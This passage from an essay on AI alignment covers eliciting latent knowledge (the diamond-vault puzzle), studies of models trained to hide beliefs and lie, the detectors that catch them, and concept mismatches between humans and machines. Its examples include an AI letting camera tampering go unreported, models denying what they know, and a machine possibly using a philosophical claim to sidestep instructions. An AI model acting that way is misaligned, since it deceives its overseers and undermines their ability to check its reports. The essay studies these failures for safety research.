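- It might surpass us in everything except knowing what it is like to be human, as the scientist Mary knew everything about colour except what red looks like.

He thinks existing research may suit these cases better. He finds it hard to believe that AI will end up only slightly smarter than us, because humans appeared so recently that we are unlikely to be near the limit of possible intelligence.

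Unlike ants, people also have language and science, and can learn new concepts. Nobody in 1348 knew what a bacterium was, but a modern doctor who arrived during the Black Death could have taught a physician something useful about fleas and infection in an afternoon. Grandmasters have already learned from AlphaZero, and mathematicians have simplified a proof that an AI found. Language also lets us give instructions about things we don't understand. For example, we can tell a machine to explain its plans or to ask before it does anything irreversible.

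Conitzer agrees that people still have a great deal to learn, but he sees no reason to be confident that we could learn everything that matters. He points out that after a century, physicists lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics. That example is weak evidence, because engineers use quantum theory to design lasers, and anyone can see whether a laser works. Lack of time seems a more serious problem. The doctor had only a few new ideas to explain. A machine that produced thousands of new ideas a day could leave us as ignorant in practice as the ants, even if we could learn any one of those ideas.

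### A diamond and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where people know what result they want but can't tell whether they have got it. An AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the security camera would show if the AI carried out a given plan. The AI then chooses a plan whose predicted video people would rate highly. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture in which nothing looks wrong.

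To predict what the camera would show after someone tampered with it, the predictor almost certainly has to represent the tampering internally. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge, because the system uses it but people can't see it. They want to train a reporter, an extra part of the AI that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

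The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it about situations where people are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. One, the direct translator, finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. For instance, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond is at one of the points on the pedestal. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

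| What happens | In the training examples? | Right answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | yes | no | no | no |
| A thief takes the diamond and clumsily tapes a photograph of it over the lens | yes | no | no | no |
| A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera undetectably | no | no | no | **yes** |

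The two reporters are like "green" and "grue", which both fit every emerald examined so far but differ about later ones. If people mislabel even one training example, the human simulator scores higher because it repeats their mistake.

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a case where it fails. Suppose the builder asks some people to operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then supply the right answers. The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate an ideally careful person, who would see through every trick that people can understand but miss the rest. If AI assistants then teach people more science, the reporter could simulate these better-educated people and still miss any trick that relied on something they hadn't learned. In the worst case, the best way to predict the video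 may not involve objects such as diamonds, so even someone who could read the predictor's state wouldn't know how to get an answer from it.

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the research group behind the puzzle, offered prizes for new ideas. *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. One proposal imagined a thief who puts up a screen with a false picture on it, a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The translator's answers would hardly change between attempts, but the simulator would switch abruptly from "no" to "yes". Training could therefore penalise abrupt changes in answers. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small change inside the predictor but a large change in what it represents, so an honest translator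 might also change its answers abruptly.

A case like this has to be possible but needn't be likely, so the breaker's successes show only that no known method is guaranteed to work. Christiano and colleagues wanted a guarantee because they feared that a method that worked on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a later essay from their group, the Alignment Research Center, suggests a more modest approach. People could look for signs that the predictor has an unusual reason for predicting that the camera will show the diamond, rather than translate everything the predictor represents.

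### Recent proofs and experiments

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about the puzzle in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if the system itself considers it the most probable. Suppose an engineer trains a system to judge whether programs are correct, and all her labels are right. Later the system must judge programs with faults too subtle for her to find. If the training method doesn't favor any of the systems that do equally well on the examples, it may produce one that predicts her verdicts instead of an honest one. If she makes mistakes during training that a system could learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible will predict her verdicts.

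The theorem is less discouraging than the paper's title, because real training methods favour some solutions over others. They may favour simpler ones, for example, and researchers can also reward a system for what happens inside it. Experiments can therefore help show which kind of reporter tends to result from training.

One way to avoid teaching a model human mistakes is to use no human answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a set of statements true or false by itself. They search for the labels with the highest score, where

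score = α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions),

and α sets the balance between the two parts. They measure the first part by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the labels. On school mathematics and common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. When the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people.

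The method finds whatever concept is most salient to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, because the model had no information about this preference. It would be more worrying if "what people believe" were more salient to a model than "what is true".

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found signs of this problem. They gave a model a correct and an incorrect solution to each of many mathematics problems, along with a remark that someone agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods for picking out the correct solution lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When they asked which political statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted the statements by political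 leaning instead.

Canavan and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They trained a detector only on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to compare safe and malicious computer commands. It ranked them correctly 87% of the time with a large model, but only 67% with a smaller one. So training on easy questions can carry over to much harder ones, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use nobody would have the right answers to check the detector against, so a failure could go unnoticed.

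A system may also know the truth and say something else. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide things. One assumed every user was a woman. It used feminine endings when translating a user's sentence into French, but when asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender. Three lie detectors that used the models' internal states or the probabilities of their answers were 81% to 85% accurate on models that were merely told to lie, but only 50% to 65% accurate on the models trained to lie, where guessing would give 50%. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning did better, at 82%, but the researchers had kept only cases where that reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

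A simple question can sometimes expose a false answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies models that give false answers on censored subjects. Asking a model to judge its own answer was a strong method of detecting the false ones.

Natural language autoencoders put a model's internal state into words and then rebuild the state from those words. This closely resembles a proposal from many entrants in the prize contest, who suggested training a second AI to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter could pass on information through its choice of words without answering honestly. The same objection applies to the autoencoders, because their training rewards accurate rebuilding of the state rather than truthful descriptions of it.

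The descriptions have still revealed facts that researchers could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained descriptions suggesting that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training data in which the messages had been translated into English but the replies had not. They could check the description against the data, but the owner of the diamond has nothing similar to check against.

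### The same word with a different concept

Even an honest reporter would mislead us if it used our words for different concepts. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and machines have to share concepts before they can share values. We state our values in terms of the things we care about, so a machine that categorizes things differently could accept every statement of our values and still apply it to the wrong things. For example, one image classifier learned to use the label "wolf" for the snow in the background of wolf photographs.

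Young children think that a tall, narrow glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. Suppose a household robot also judges amounts by height alone, and a parent tells it to give two children the same amount of juice.

| Glass | Area of the base | Height of the juice | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 40 cm² | 10 cm | 400 ml |
| Narrow | 20 cm² | 10 cm | 200 ml |

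The robot values fairness as much as the parent does, and it has obeyed the instruction as it understands it. If the parent had trained it only with identical glasses, nobody would have noticed a problem. More lessons about fairness wouldn't help, because the robot needs the concept of volume.

A machine can also misread people by assuming that they see a situation as it does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes Alice, who would rather get her coffee from a bakery than from a fast-food restaurant, however far she has to walk. Sometimes the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she doesn't realise that she can cut through it. Suppose a machine watches her make three trips, and the streets lead to the bakery only on the first.

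| Alice prefers | She knows about the unlocked buildings | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the bakery | yes | bakery | bakery | bakery |
| the bakery | no | bakery | fast food | fast food |
| fast food | yes or no | fast food | fast food | fast food |

Alice goes to the bakery once and then to the fast-food restaurant twice, which fits only the second row. A machine that assumes she knows about the buildings must treat at least one trip as a mistake. It will probably conclude that she prefers fast food, because that requires one mistake instead of two. In simulations with simple mazes, a program that made this assumption confidently reached the wrong conclusion. A program that considered both what the walker wanted and what she had noticed reached the right one, and the judgments of 100 human participants were much closer to this program's than to the first program's.

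Alice arguably lacks a fact rather than a concept, since she knows what an unlocked building is. The successful program also worked out her preferences and her view of the city together, so a machine needn't understand someone's concepts before it starts to understand their values. But the example shows that it can't reliably understand their values while ignoring their concepts.

Rane and colleagues want machines to understand words as well as we would expect a reasonable person to. That standard would suit the robot with the juice. But a superintelligent machine with only human concepts would be like the humans who could only build bridges and spear anteaters. It would be more useful if it kept its own concepts and also learned ours, so that it could translate between them or teach us new words.

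### Human concepts that match nothing

Some human concepts don't correspond to anything in the world. Conitzer mentions that people may care about what happens to ghosts, which puts an AI in a difficult position once it realises that ghosts don't exist. Suppose a family believes their grandmother's ghost lives in the attic. They tell their household AI not to disturb the ghost, and later ask whether the ghost is happy.

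The question is easier to handle than the instruction. A human simulator would say the ghost is happy if the family would think so. A direct translator would look for something that corresponds to the ghost and find nothing. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be here, and Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to plain questions about things like the diamond. But an honest person would say there is no ghost, so a reporter needs to be able to reject a question as well as answer it.

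A family's instruction not to disturb the ghost in their attic is harder because the ghost doesn't exist, so nothing the AI does could disturb it. Taken literally, the instruction would allow the AI to demolish the attic. The AI could instead leave the attic exactly as it is, or do whatever keeps the family believing that the ghost is undisturbed. It could also tell them that there is no ghost and ask what they want now. One family member might then lose interest in the attic, while another might still want their grandmother's things left alone.

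Asking will often work, because people usually have reasons for a wish that still hold after they give up a mistaken belief. Farmers who stopped believing in witches still wanted to protect their crops. But someone who wants most of all to speak to a ghost may have no other wish that the AI could satisfy instead.

Those of us who don't believe in ghosts can easily see what is wrong with the family's instruction. A machine that understood more than we do might find the same fault with a concept we rely on. Some philosophers already argue that nobody has the kind of free will needed to deserve punishment. Difficulties like this support Conitzer's suggestion that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the problems of philosophy. He adds that we might still find reasonably good solutions, as computer scientists do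 for problems they can't solve perfectly.

Suppose a machine that advised judges told us that "deserve" matches nothing in the world, and stopped considering what people deserve. It might have made a discovery, or it might have found an excuse to ignore an instruction. We would have to question it to find out which, and we could trust its answers only if we had already solved the problem of the two reporters.
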